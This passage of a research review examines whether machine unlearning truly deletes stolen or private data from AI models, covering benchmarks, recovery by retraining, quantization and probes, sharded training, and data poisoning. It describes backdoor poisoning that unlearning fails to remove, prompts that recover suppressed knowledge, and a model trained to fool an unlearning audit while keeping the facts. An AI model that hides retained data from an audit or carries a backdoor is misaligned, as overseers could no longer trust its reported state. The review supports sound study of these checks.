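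The experiments used three methods with a range of settings. RMU turns the model's activations toward a random direction, while Representation Rerouting turns them away from their original direction. SatImp raises the error on the forget set, giving some tokens more weight than others.

None of the three methods reached the target. All of them made the model worse on the forget set, but also on the neighbors and the unseen items. SatImp came closest. Wei and colleagues first used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which might explain why the neighbors suffered. But the general pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment with the neighbors themselves as the retain set. It seems that the methods removed some of the model's ability to handle biographies or old novels in general, instead of only those in the forget set.

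For the artists, removing one client's messages could therefore make the model worse at ordinary messages about commissions and affect what it knows about clients who never asked for anything. I think this is the most informative of the benchmark results for stolen data, though it has limits. A message that appears 256 times is an extreme case. One that appears less often might be easier to remove, but it would also be harder to tell whether the removal had worked. On biographies planted only once in the same model, the best membership inference test had an AUC of 0.57, so an unlearning method could show very little improvement.

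### The best results so far

In the strongest recent comparison, from November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT against six other methods on eight benchmarks. A method's ranking can depend on its settings, so they tried about 2,400 settings and compared the whole trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95 out of a perfect score of 1, and the next best method averaged 0.90. The researchers invented PINT themselves, but they searched for good settings for the competing methods more thoroughly than most papers do.

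On MUSE's news articles, PINT could cut word-for-word reproduction to the level of the retrained model while keeping 91 percent of the model's usefulness, compared with 83 percent for gradient ascent and 68 percent for RMU. On questions about the same articles, every method, including PINT, lost at least a third of the model's usefulness before it reached the retrained model's score. By this measure, unlearning can now remove a text's wording with fairly little loss of usefulness, but removing its facts still causes a large loss.

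PINT did best on a test that measures a statistical trace of the training data instead of the model's output. The researchers added random noise to some training items, then checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91 percent of the model's usefulness, compared with 63 percent for the best alternative. On a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, PINT reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, close to guessing, while general knowledge dropped by only 0.2 points.

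Other methods do well on some measures and fail on others. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that its method, PRISM, reduced both reproduction of the Harry Potter books and correct answers to questions about them to zero. The retrained model in MUSE scored 14.3 and 28.9 on these measures, so PRISM's scores fell below the target. Its privacy score of −28.4 percent was also well outside MUSE's accepted range of −5 to 5 percent.

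Shankar and colleagues found that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They distinguish between a model that stops giving an answer, one that retains weaker internal traces of the data, and one that has truly forgotten it. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model stops giving the answer, and a separate test measures whether someone can recover it.

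None of these experiments involved a real person's request to remove private data from a product in use. A lab honoring such a request would have to deal with more than the weights, because the same data can survive in places such as search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI assistants, according to the survey by Xu and colleagues. If a stolen message is still in a document store that the assistant searches, the assistant can give out the client's address even if the weights no longer contain it.

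## Tests of whether unlearned data can be recovered

If an unlearned model stops giving out a client's address, the address may have been deleted from the weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that the model still stores it but has learned not to produce it. To tell deletion from suppression, researchers change the unlearned model slightly, or look inside it, and check whether the address turns up.

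Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give deletion an exact meaning. Take the stolen message that puts Dana at 14 Mill Lane, and imagine a second training run in which the message says 16. The two runs produce different weights. If unlearning deletes the address, nobody can tell from the weights afterward which number the message contained. In symbols,

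I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the house number, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Computing this for a large model is impractical, but recovery provides evidence about it. If someone alters the model without adding any information about Dana, and it then gives the right number far more often than guessing would allow, the number must already have been in the weights. This reasoning holds only if the alteration contains no hint of the number and a model not trained on the message doesn't improve under the same alteration. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the number is gone, since a different alteration might have recovered it.

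### Retraining on other forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger had Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 facts each, then retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose independent facts, so learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If unlearning has only trained the model not to output such facts, retraining on 628 of them may undo that training and bring back the rest.

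The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in its main training run: the years of major 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5 percent of the accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep. They measured

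recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

on the group of facts left out of the retraining. For facts from the main run, the rate was above 88 percent with every method.

Even when researchers strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the years the model had been trained to forget. A lab could therefore badly damage its model without deleting the data.

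The researchers also checked the test on a model they knew contained hidden information. They taught it invented birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right, and then unlearned some of them by adjusting only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35 percent, but retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. The test can still miss hidden facts, for example if an unlearning method hides each one in a different part of the model.

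Retraining a model on text unrelated to the forgotten facts can also reverse unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, describe earlier work that did this by tuning models on a small set of harmless examples.

### A corrected result and scraped data

Deeb and Roger's fourth set consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the model learned in fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered these too. A reviewer's question about duplicate names then led to the discovery that some people appeared more than once with different birthdays. With the error fixed, retraining could still recover most of the birthdays after RMU, but not after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. The results for facts from the main training run did not change.

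For the first two methods, the recovery rate on the corrected birthdays was below 35 percent. The original model can't score above 100 percent, so the unlearned models' accuracy was also below 35 percent. A model never trained on those birthdays reached 31.2 percent after retraining on the other birthdays. Little or nothing was left to recover, which makes this some of the better evidence that approximate unlearning can delete some information.

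The contrast with facts from the main run suggests that a crawled message is harder to remove than the fine-tuned items in TOFU and MUSE, so good scores on those benchmarks may overstate how well a method works on scraped data. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset.

The birthdays are also random, unlike the other facts. A client's address is just as arbitrary, but the model learned it at the same stage as the historical dates. The dates of major events probably also appeared many times in the corpus, while a stolen message may have appeared once. The Hubble biographies could help to separate these explanations, because they are invented but the models learned them in the main run. For now, a lab has more reason to expect unlearning to work on a user's chat that was added in fine-tuning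 than on a message from a crawl.

### Reduced precision

Companies and hobbyists often store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can undo unlearning without any retraining. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w in a block with

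Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = largest weight in the block / 2ᴺ⁻¹

and N is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 42. At 4 bits both values round to 50, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 40.6 and 42.2, and the change survives. A move of 2 can still matter at 4 bits if it happens to cross a rounding boundary, but for evenly spread weights this happens only 2/25, or 8 percent, of the time.

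Unlearning usually makes small changes because developers want to protect the rest of the model. The highest learning rate in MUSE is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate in the training of Llama 3 8B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their own tests on MUSE's news articles, with these results:

| Model | Reproducing the articles, full precision | Same, 4 bits | Questions about the articles, full precision | Same, 4 bits |
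|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Ascent with retain term | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

After rounding, the NPO model reproduced the articles almost as well as the rounded original. The retrained model barely changed, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the articles. At full precision, models unlearned with the methods that protect other knowledge kept on average 21 percent of what they should have forgotten, and this rose to 83 percent at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, and two more elaborate 4-bit techniques gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

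Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a partial fix that makes larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. With this fix, an NPO model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books reproduced none of the text even at 4 bits, but its score on questions about retained material fell from 57.0 to 46.1 at full precision. A variant based on gradient ascent fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness.

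Unlearned data can return without anyone attacking the model. A lab could unlearn the stolen messages, test the full model, and then bring the messages back by compressing the model for release. The lab should at least repeat its tests on every version it ships.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych trained probes on the activations of the original and unlearned models to tell whether an item belonged to the forget set. They call the information that both models still share "residual knowledge" and measure it in bits, with a maximum of one bit because the question is yes-or-no.

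On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the data. The gradient ascent model still passed TOFU's usual test, with a forget quality of 0.55. Residual knowledge also correlated with how often further training reversed the unlearning. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 in three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference test.

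RMU does best on this test, yet Deeb and Roger recovered facts after RMU in every set they tried, including the birthdays. The results probably differ because RMU scrambles activations, which a probe reads, while the weights can still hold the information. A high score is therefore good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low score is weak evidence that it worked. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. Their probe also tests whether the model recognizes a message as one it was meant to forget, not whether the address in it can be recovered.

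They suggest using the probes to make a model decline questions that touch on leftover data. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the check compares the unlearned model with the original, so the lab would have to keep a copy that still contains the stolen messages.

### Forecasting recovery, and models that resisted it

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether an unlearned model's internal activations can predict what retraining will bring back. They examined 398 public models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by one of eight methods. They asked each model questions that point to a forgotten author without naming the person. They then took the activations from the middle and later layers, approximated what the remaining layers would do with them, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten most likely tokens. They counted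 only questions on which the model didn't output the name. A score of 0 matches a model that was never trained on the authors, and 1 matches the original model.

In 85 percent of the models, the name was more accessible than in the retrained model, and the median score was 0.69. Song and colleagues then trained a selection of the models again on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (0.35). But the correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual benchmark, which are the ones whose recovery a lab would most want to predict.

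The audit's AUC for predicting which facts would return was between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. A lab might therefore use the audit to judge whether a model is likely to regain unlearned facts, but not to assure a particular client that an address is gone.

When Song and colleagues trained a model with more weight on lowering its audit score, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back rose from 28.3 to 38.7 percent. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect without removing them from the model. A lab that tunes its unlearning to pass an audit therefore needs a second test that it hasn't tuned against.

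Some models did withstand retraining. Song and colleagues picked out models that a separate audit had rated as deeply unlearned. Those that used gradient ascent with a retain term recovered only 2.5 percent of the facts, and those that used RMU recovered none. Models that used the same two methods but had low ratings recovered 80.0 and 69.5 percent, respectively, so the settings can evidently matter as much as the method. The deeply unlearned gradient ascent models also stayed about as useful as the others, but the RMU models have no usefulness score. All of these models had learned the facts in fine-tuning, as was the case with the birthdays that Deeb and Roger could not recover. Neither study shows a method that deletes facts learned in the main training run.

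Methods designed to resist retraining have a poor record so far. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise and recovered the information after trying a wider range of training settings.

### Slightly altered pictures

For pictures, a tester can leave the model alone and change the input. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied networks that sort pictures into categories. They made changes too small to see in the forgotten pictures and compared how often the unlearned and retrained models still chose the right category:

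r = share correct in the unlearned model / share correct in the retrained model

This ratio is also called residual knowledge, but it differs from the measure in bits. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still recognizes slightly altered versions of a picture it was meant to forget. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ratio was above 1 for more than 7 percent of the forgotten pictures.

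The proposed remedy, RURK, trains the model to get the altered copies wrong as well. After RURK, the model needed more than 30 passes through the forgotten pictures to relearn them, while a model retrained without them needed about 17. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never seen the pictures, so relearning them more slowly than the retrained model is also a departure from the ideal. The 7 percent figure comes from networks that only classify pictures, so it can't be applied to an image generator that may have memorized a stolen drawing.

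### Unlearning poisoned data

Data poisoning can also be used to test deletion, because the tester knows what effect the planted items had. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against four kinds of poisoning in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, revised January 2026). They gave each method every poisoned item as its forget set, which is a more complete list than a lab would have if it had found only some of the reposts. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the computing power used for the original training.

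The eight methods included gradient ascent with and without a retain term, further training on the clean data with and without added noise, and retraining only the last layers. The researchers used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on movie reviews. These were the four kinds of poisoning:

- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general. In one test, 750 altered pictures out of 50,000 cut accuracy to 81.7 percent. Further training on the clean pictures raised it to 87.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent of a retrained model. Further training of only the last layers lowered it to 71.2 percent.

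- Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge one chosen picture. The attack itself worked on only about 30 percent of the pictures chosen, but where it did, no method fully removed the effect. Gradient ascent helped somewhat, at a cost of well over 10 percent in accuracy.

- Backdoor poisoning makes the language model give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appears in a review. None of the methods removed it.

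- Gaussian poisoning hides random noise in training items and has almost no effect on how the model behaves. No method fully removed its trace from both models without a large loss of accuracy.

No method handled all four, and success in one setting was a poor predictor of success in another. Adding noise during further training worked best against Gaussian poisoning in the image classifier, but in GPT-2 it reduced accuracy by roughly 10 percent.

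The Gaussian test works a little like a secret watermark. The tester adds a faint random pattern to each chosen picture and keeps a record of it. After training and unlearning, the tester takes the clean version of the picture and computes the gradient g, which gives how fast the model's error would change with each pixel. The test then measures how well the gradient lines up with the hidden pattern ξ:

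I = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

where ε is the strength of the noise. If the pattern has no influence on the model, I varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the average over many pictures is clearly different from zero, some influence remains.

In one run with 750 pictures, the average was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after. The remaining trace was more than six times what chance alone would typically produce, which is about 1/√750, or 0.037. The trace was still very hard to detect in any single picture. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of fresh patterns, the test flagged 2.8 percent of the planted ones before unlearning and 1.5 percent after the best method. A standard membership inference test had so little power at this threshold that most methods appeared to have succeeded.

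PINT later made such noise undetectable, which is an advance on the eight methods, but passing this test doesn't show that a model would also withstand retraining.

### From poisoned items to stolen files

The failures to unlearn targeted and backdoor poisoning are weak evidence about stolen files, because a drawing that thieves repost unaltered was not designed to distort a model. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, and both suggest that ordinary files may be easier to remove. In a simplified classifier, removing poisoned pictures moved the ideal weights much further than removing the same number of random clean ones. In a small simulation, the poison had moved the weights in a direction that further training on clean data barely affects.

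The Gaussian result applies better here because the noise isn't designed to change what the model does. It shows that a model can pass the usual tests while the items it was supposed to forget still influence its weights. A client's house number also slightly resembles the noise, because nothing else in the corpus helps to predict it. But the image classifier was trained on its pictures 100 times, whereas a large model may be trained on a stolen message once. For text, the researchers added the noise to the embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the model, so no message on a website could contain it. The artists also can't run this test on files that are already in a corpus, because somebody has to add the noise before training.

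### If outsiders can only chat with the model

A lab can argue that someone who only chats with its model can't retrain it, round its weights or read its activations. Deeb and Roger partly agree, noting that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. If a client only wants to keep strangers from learning an address, suppressing it in a model hosted on the lab's own servers may be enough.

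Chat access can be enough to recover information that unlearning has suppressed. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions brought back information after unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method. They also cite work in which people got around RMU, another unlearning method, with handwritten prompts even though it had resisted many automated attacks.

Some companies also let customers train a model further without giving them the weights. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. A customer with the same kind of access could try to reverse unlearning.

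The reply fails entirely for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain the model on other material or compress its weights to 4 bits. Methods that act only while the model is running, by changing the prompt or editing activations, offer even less protection, because someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave them out. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, also warns that these methods may suppress outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact.

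Limited access also makes it harder to verify deletion. Goel and colleagues argue that behavioral checks give the weakest assurance and that a trustworthy audit requires access to the model's internals. Only the lab, or an auditor it allows to inspect the weights, can run such an audit on a closed model.

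## Retraining without the data

If a lab retrains a model from random starting weights on a corpus that no longer contains the stolen messages, the new model contains nothing from them for a recovery test to find. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore use retraining as the standard for every method that needs less computation. They point out that the weights alone can't show whether a model learned from a file, because training on different data can produce the same weights. The evidence that the file's influence is gone is therefore a training procedure that never used the file.

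The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the earlier search was. If one repost of a message stays in the corpus, the new model learns from it just as the old one did. Starting the new run from an earlier version of the model, or training on text that the old model wrote, could also bring the message back.

### Incomplete forget sets

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the bad data. They put a small white patch in the corner of 500 photographs, 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, and gave all of them the same label. The trained model then chose that label for other pictures with the patch. They removed a random share of the altered photographs, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the patch still triggered that label.

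Retraining made no difference when the developer knew of less than 80 percent of the altered photographs, and even 80 percent was not enough to remove the effect. The new model learned the same behavior from the hundred that remained. By contrast, when the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, retraining helped more as the developer identified more of the mislabeled items.

A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the patch's effect when the developer knew of only 10 percent of the altered photographs. It doesn't retrain. It estimates how important each weight is to the known bad items (f) and to the training data as a whole (d), and shrinks a weight only if f is more than α times d:

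new weight = old weight × min(λ × d / f, 1)

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) has two settings, α and λ, which the developer chooses. On CIFAR-10, SSD lowered accuracy on other pictures by 8.9 percentage points and did not correct the model's confusion between cats and dogs. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues found that this confusion was spread over many weights, while a few weights mattered far more than the rest for the model's response to the patch.

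*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on SSD with a steadier estimate of importance and a better way to choose the settings. In tests where the developer knew of anywhere from one poisoned picture to all of them, the method corrected 93.7 percent of the poison, compared with 83.4 percent for SSD and 40.7 percent for retraining. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average, compared with 5.7 percent for SSD.

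Another option is to look for the missing items. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one wrong output and estimate how much each training item contributed to it:

influence = −(gradient for the output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training item)

where H describes how the error curves around the current weights. They then blur, rotate or recolor the test picture, give it a random label, and compute the influence again. Poisoned items lose influence under nearly all of these changes, while most clean ones don't. Retraining without the flagged items removed the poison in tests of three kinds of attack. A lab might use the same idea to trace an address that its model gave out, and so find paraphrases that no hash would match. But these tests used small image classifiers, and checking billions of documents this way would be expensive.

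### Mirrors, crops and paraphrases

The 80 percent result doesn't carry over directly to a stolen archive. All 500 altered photographs trained the model in the same habit, so any hundred of them could preserve it. Each of the 20,000 stolen items has its own content, so a lab that finds every copy of 16,000 of them and retrains has removed those 16,000, even though it missed the rest.

The comparison is closer for copies of a single item. If reposters made 64 copies of the message with Dana's address and the lab finds 80 percent of them, about 13 remain. That is not far below the 16 copies that let the larger Hubble model fill in a missing detail after training on 100 billion tokens, so retraining might do little for Dana in a corpus of that size.

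An imperfect search does more good when there are fewer copies. Suppose there are 16 mirrors and the search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent, so the lab probably can't claim exact unlearning. But the lab should expect only one or two copies to remain, and a model trained on so few is unlikely to repeat the address.

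Goel, Prabhu and colleagues removed a random sample of the bad data, but the copies a real search misses aren't random. A hash search finds unaltered copies and misses heavily cropped drawings and reworded messages. The lab could find 95 percent of the copies and still leave every paraphrase in the corpus, and paraphrases were enough to teach the Hubble models facts about a person.

SSD might help here, since the copies the lab found have the same content as those it missed. But the experiments with SSD removed a trigger from classifiers, not a memorized sentence from a language model. The lab would also have to suppress thousands of unrelated messages without damaging the rest of the model.

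### What another training run costs

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the most expensive training run known by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, covers hardware and energy. Tenfold growth in a little over three years means costs about doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5 times a year, while an older Epoch AI estimate, based on 45 leading models, was 2.4 times a year. Companies rarely publish these costs and Poleg's chart covers only some models, so the most expensive run may have cost more.

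Retraining a model should still cost far less than developing it did. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A lab that already has a working training recipe can skip most of that work.

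The largest labs could afford to rerun training after a serious breach, but no lab could do so for every removal request. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million rerun would equal about 5 percent of that quarter's spending.

Time may be the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. If a run would take longer than roughly that, a company does better to start later with improved chips and methods. A rerun also occupies chips that the lab could use to train its next model, and it produces more emissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training Grok 4 caused emissions equivalent to 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide.

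Retraining is much easier for small models. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in three days, using 512 chips. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu assume for similar hardware, this would cost about $55,000 to $110,000.

Better methods also make it cheaper to replace an old model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. A replacement trained with a new method doesn't meet the definition of exact unlearning, which compares two runs of the same procedure, but it would be just as free of the artists' files.

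### Leaving the data out of the next model

Labs keep training new models anyway, so the cheapest way to retrain without the stolen files is to leave them out of the next model's training data. The main extra cost is finding them. Until the new model is ready, though, people keep using the old one, which was trained on the stolen files.

How long that takes depends on what counts as a new model. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 a year later, and OpenAI took nearly two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Companies release new versions much more often, sometimes every few months, but a new version may be the old weights with further training. Denain and Wu mention that companies can build commercial models this way, with a small amount of extra training on an existing model. The result retains whatever the older model memorized, even if the new data is clean. A lab that promises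 to leave the files out of its "next model" should therefore say whether it will train that model from scratch.

A model retrained from scratch can still learn the removed data from its predecessor. Labs use existing models to write synthetic training data, and in distillation they train one model to imitate another's outputs. If the old model memorized Dana's message, it may put the address into some of this text. Suppose it writes 100 million documents and the address turns up in one of every 10 million. The new corpus then contains the address ten times, even if the old corpus had it only once. The wording around it would probably vary, so deduplication could miss the repeats. A message the old model barely memorized would turn up far less often, if at all.

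Distillation can also pass traces of a stolen file to a company that never had it. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. They also note that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this weak evidence of distillation because GLM-5 could have learned it from AI-written text on the web. Either explanation is unwelcome for the artists, because in both cases one model's output becomes another's training data.

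The lab can reduce the risk by also searching the synthetic data for the stolen files and by recording which model wrote each document. Generating the data with a model that never trained on the files is safer, if the lab has a good enough one.

### Splitting the corpus into shards

Some training designs make later removal cheaper. The best known is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

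1. The lab divides the corpus at random into S parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training.

2. It divides each shard into R slices. It trains on one slice, saves the weights, adds the next slice, trains on both, saves again, and continues until it has used the whole shard.

3. To answer a question, the lab runs all S models and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote.

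4. To remove an item, it goes back to the weights it saved just before that item's slice and repeats the training from there. The other models don't change.

Take a corpus of two billion items, a training run that costs $100 million, 20 shards and 50 slices per shard. Removing one file affects one shard, or 5 percent of the corpus. On average the lab has to repeat a share of that shard's training equal to

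2/3 + 1/(3R)

which is 67.3 percent for 50 slices. The removal costs about $3.4 million, or a thirtieth of a full rerun.

If the lab removes K randomly scattered items at once, the number of items it must train on again is, on average,

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

where N is the size of the corpus. This formula leaves out the savings from slicing, which shrink as more items fall into the same shard. In the example it gives:

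| Scattered items to remove | Share of the corpus to retrain on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $5 million |
| 8 | 34% | $34 million |
| 16 | 56% | $56 million |
| 60 | 95% | $95 million |
| 20,000 | practically 100% | $100 million |

Sixteen mirrors of one message are thus enough to eliminate most of the benefit of sharding, and the full archive eliminates all of it. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit disappeared once there were more than about three deletion requests per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024), a paper on a rival approach, lists simultaneous requests on several shards among SISA's limitations.

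The lab can reduce retraining by grouping data that people are likely to want removed, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest. In the example, if it puts everything of doubtful provenance into the last slice of one shard, it can drop all of it for about $200,000. It could also keep near-copies together, so that 16 mirrors affect one shard instead of about 11.

The measured speedups fit the formulas well. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images for which the right answer was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

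Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues nearly closed the accuracy gap on another image set by starting all the models from one they had already trained on public data. This helps little when the training data comes from a web crawl, because the public data could contain the stolen file, which would then affect every model. A language model built this way would also have to run 20 models to answer each question. Work on SISA still centers on image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

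An important advantage of SISA is that nobody has to know at training time which files are stolen, as long as the lab records where it put each file.

Someone who wants to slow down removal can exploit sharded designs like this, for instance by posting many altered copies of an item that end up in different shards. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) demonstrated a related attack on certified removal, a method for simple linear models that makes a quick correction and retrains only when its error estimate grows too large. They altered training items slightly so that removing them pushed the estimate over the limit and forced full retraining, which is about a thousand times slower than a correction.

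### Modules that the lab can drop

FlexOlmo keeps each collection of data in a separate part of a single model. It is a mixture of experts, a network made up of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Shi and colleagues first trained a model on public web text. For each of seven other collections, such as news, code and Reddit posts, they then trained one new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that the experts would work together despite being trained separately. They then joined the experts, giving each its own entry in the router. The lab can remove a collection by deleting its expert and router entry, without retraining.

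The full FlexOlmo model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. To measure how keeping the data apart affected performance, Shi and colleagues compared a smaller version, with four experts, to an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together. The smaller version scored 47.8, while the ordinary model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Deleting the news expert from the full model made it worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

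They also tried to extract documents from the mathematics collection. They succeeded with 0.7 percent of the documents when the model included the mathematics expert. They also extracted 0.1 percent from a public model that had not been trained on the collection, apparently because some of the text was predictable.

The guarantee has a small gap if the lab uses an optional last step, tuning the whole router on public documents that resemble each closed collection. The remaining router entries then depend slightly on the deleted collection, because it helped determine which documents the lab chose. Repeating this step without the collection would close the gap and take fairly little compute.

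Whether a lab can remove a stolen file depends mainly on which expert learned from it. If a crawler found the file on the open web, it is probably in the public model, which the lab can't drop. If the file came from a data broker or from users' chats, and the lab gave that source its own expert, the lab can remove everything from the source in one step, without knowing which files were stolen. This would be especially useful for purchased data, since a buyer may learn only later that the seller lied about where the data came from.

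### Confining data to chosen weights

A lab can also reserve some weights for data that it may want to remove, and delete those weights later. During training, it multiplies the gradient for a labeled item by a mask m:

new weights = old weights − η × m × gradient

The mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others, so the labeled item changes only the reserved ones.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early form of this idea, tested on a language model with only 28 million parameters. The method worked especially well when only some of the unwanted text was labeled, but performance on the remaining text fell in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a version that does less damage. When some articles were mislabeled, it removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with a better trade-off than leaving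 out the biology articles. Unlabeled biology text still changed mainly the reserved weights, probably because those weights already handled the subject.

This tolerance for missing labels might help a lab that has only an incomplete list of stolen files, though the lab would still need at least some correct labels during training. The method may also work less well for stolen data than for biology, because biology is a distinct subject, while an unlabeled stolen message has no obvious reason to end up in the weights reserved for stolen data.

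*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a design that works without anyone identifying the unwanted data. Each training sequence activates the model's shared neurons plus a few set aside for memorization. These extra neurons are active less often, so other text interferes less with what they learn, and details specific to one sequence build up there quickly. The lab can then switch them off. In principle, this would protect a stolen message even if nobody had noticed it in the training data. But the design only limits memorization in the shared neurons. If reworded copies of a message each activate different extra neurons, the shared neurons could still learn an address that appears in all of them.

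### Filtering before training

If the lab learns of the theft before training starts, it can filter out the files. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtering on a much larger scale, to keep dangerous knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Its strictest filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 percent from the final phase. The study presents filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering even when anyone can download the weights, the setting where the unlearning methods did worst in recovery tests.

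A filter for the stolen archive would remove only about one item in 100,000 from a corpus of two billion, so the loss of capability should be too small to notice. The filter would use a blocklist of file hashes and the addresses of known reposts. Like a search after training, it would miss crops and paraphrases, and it can't remove the files' influence from a model trained on them before anyone reported the theft.

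## What can be proved about deletion

A lab that retrains without the stolen files knows it has done so, but everyone else needs evidence. The artists have the original files but usually no more access to the model than any other customer. An outside auditor may also see the weights and training records if the lab cooperates. The lab can see everything, but its statement won't settle a dispute because it has an interest in the outcome.

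### Did the model train on the files?

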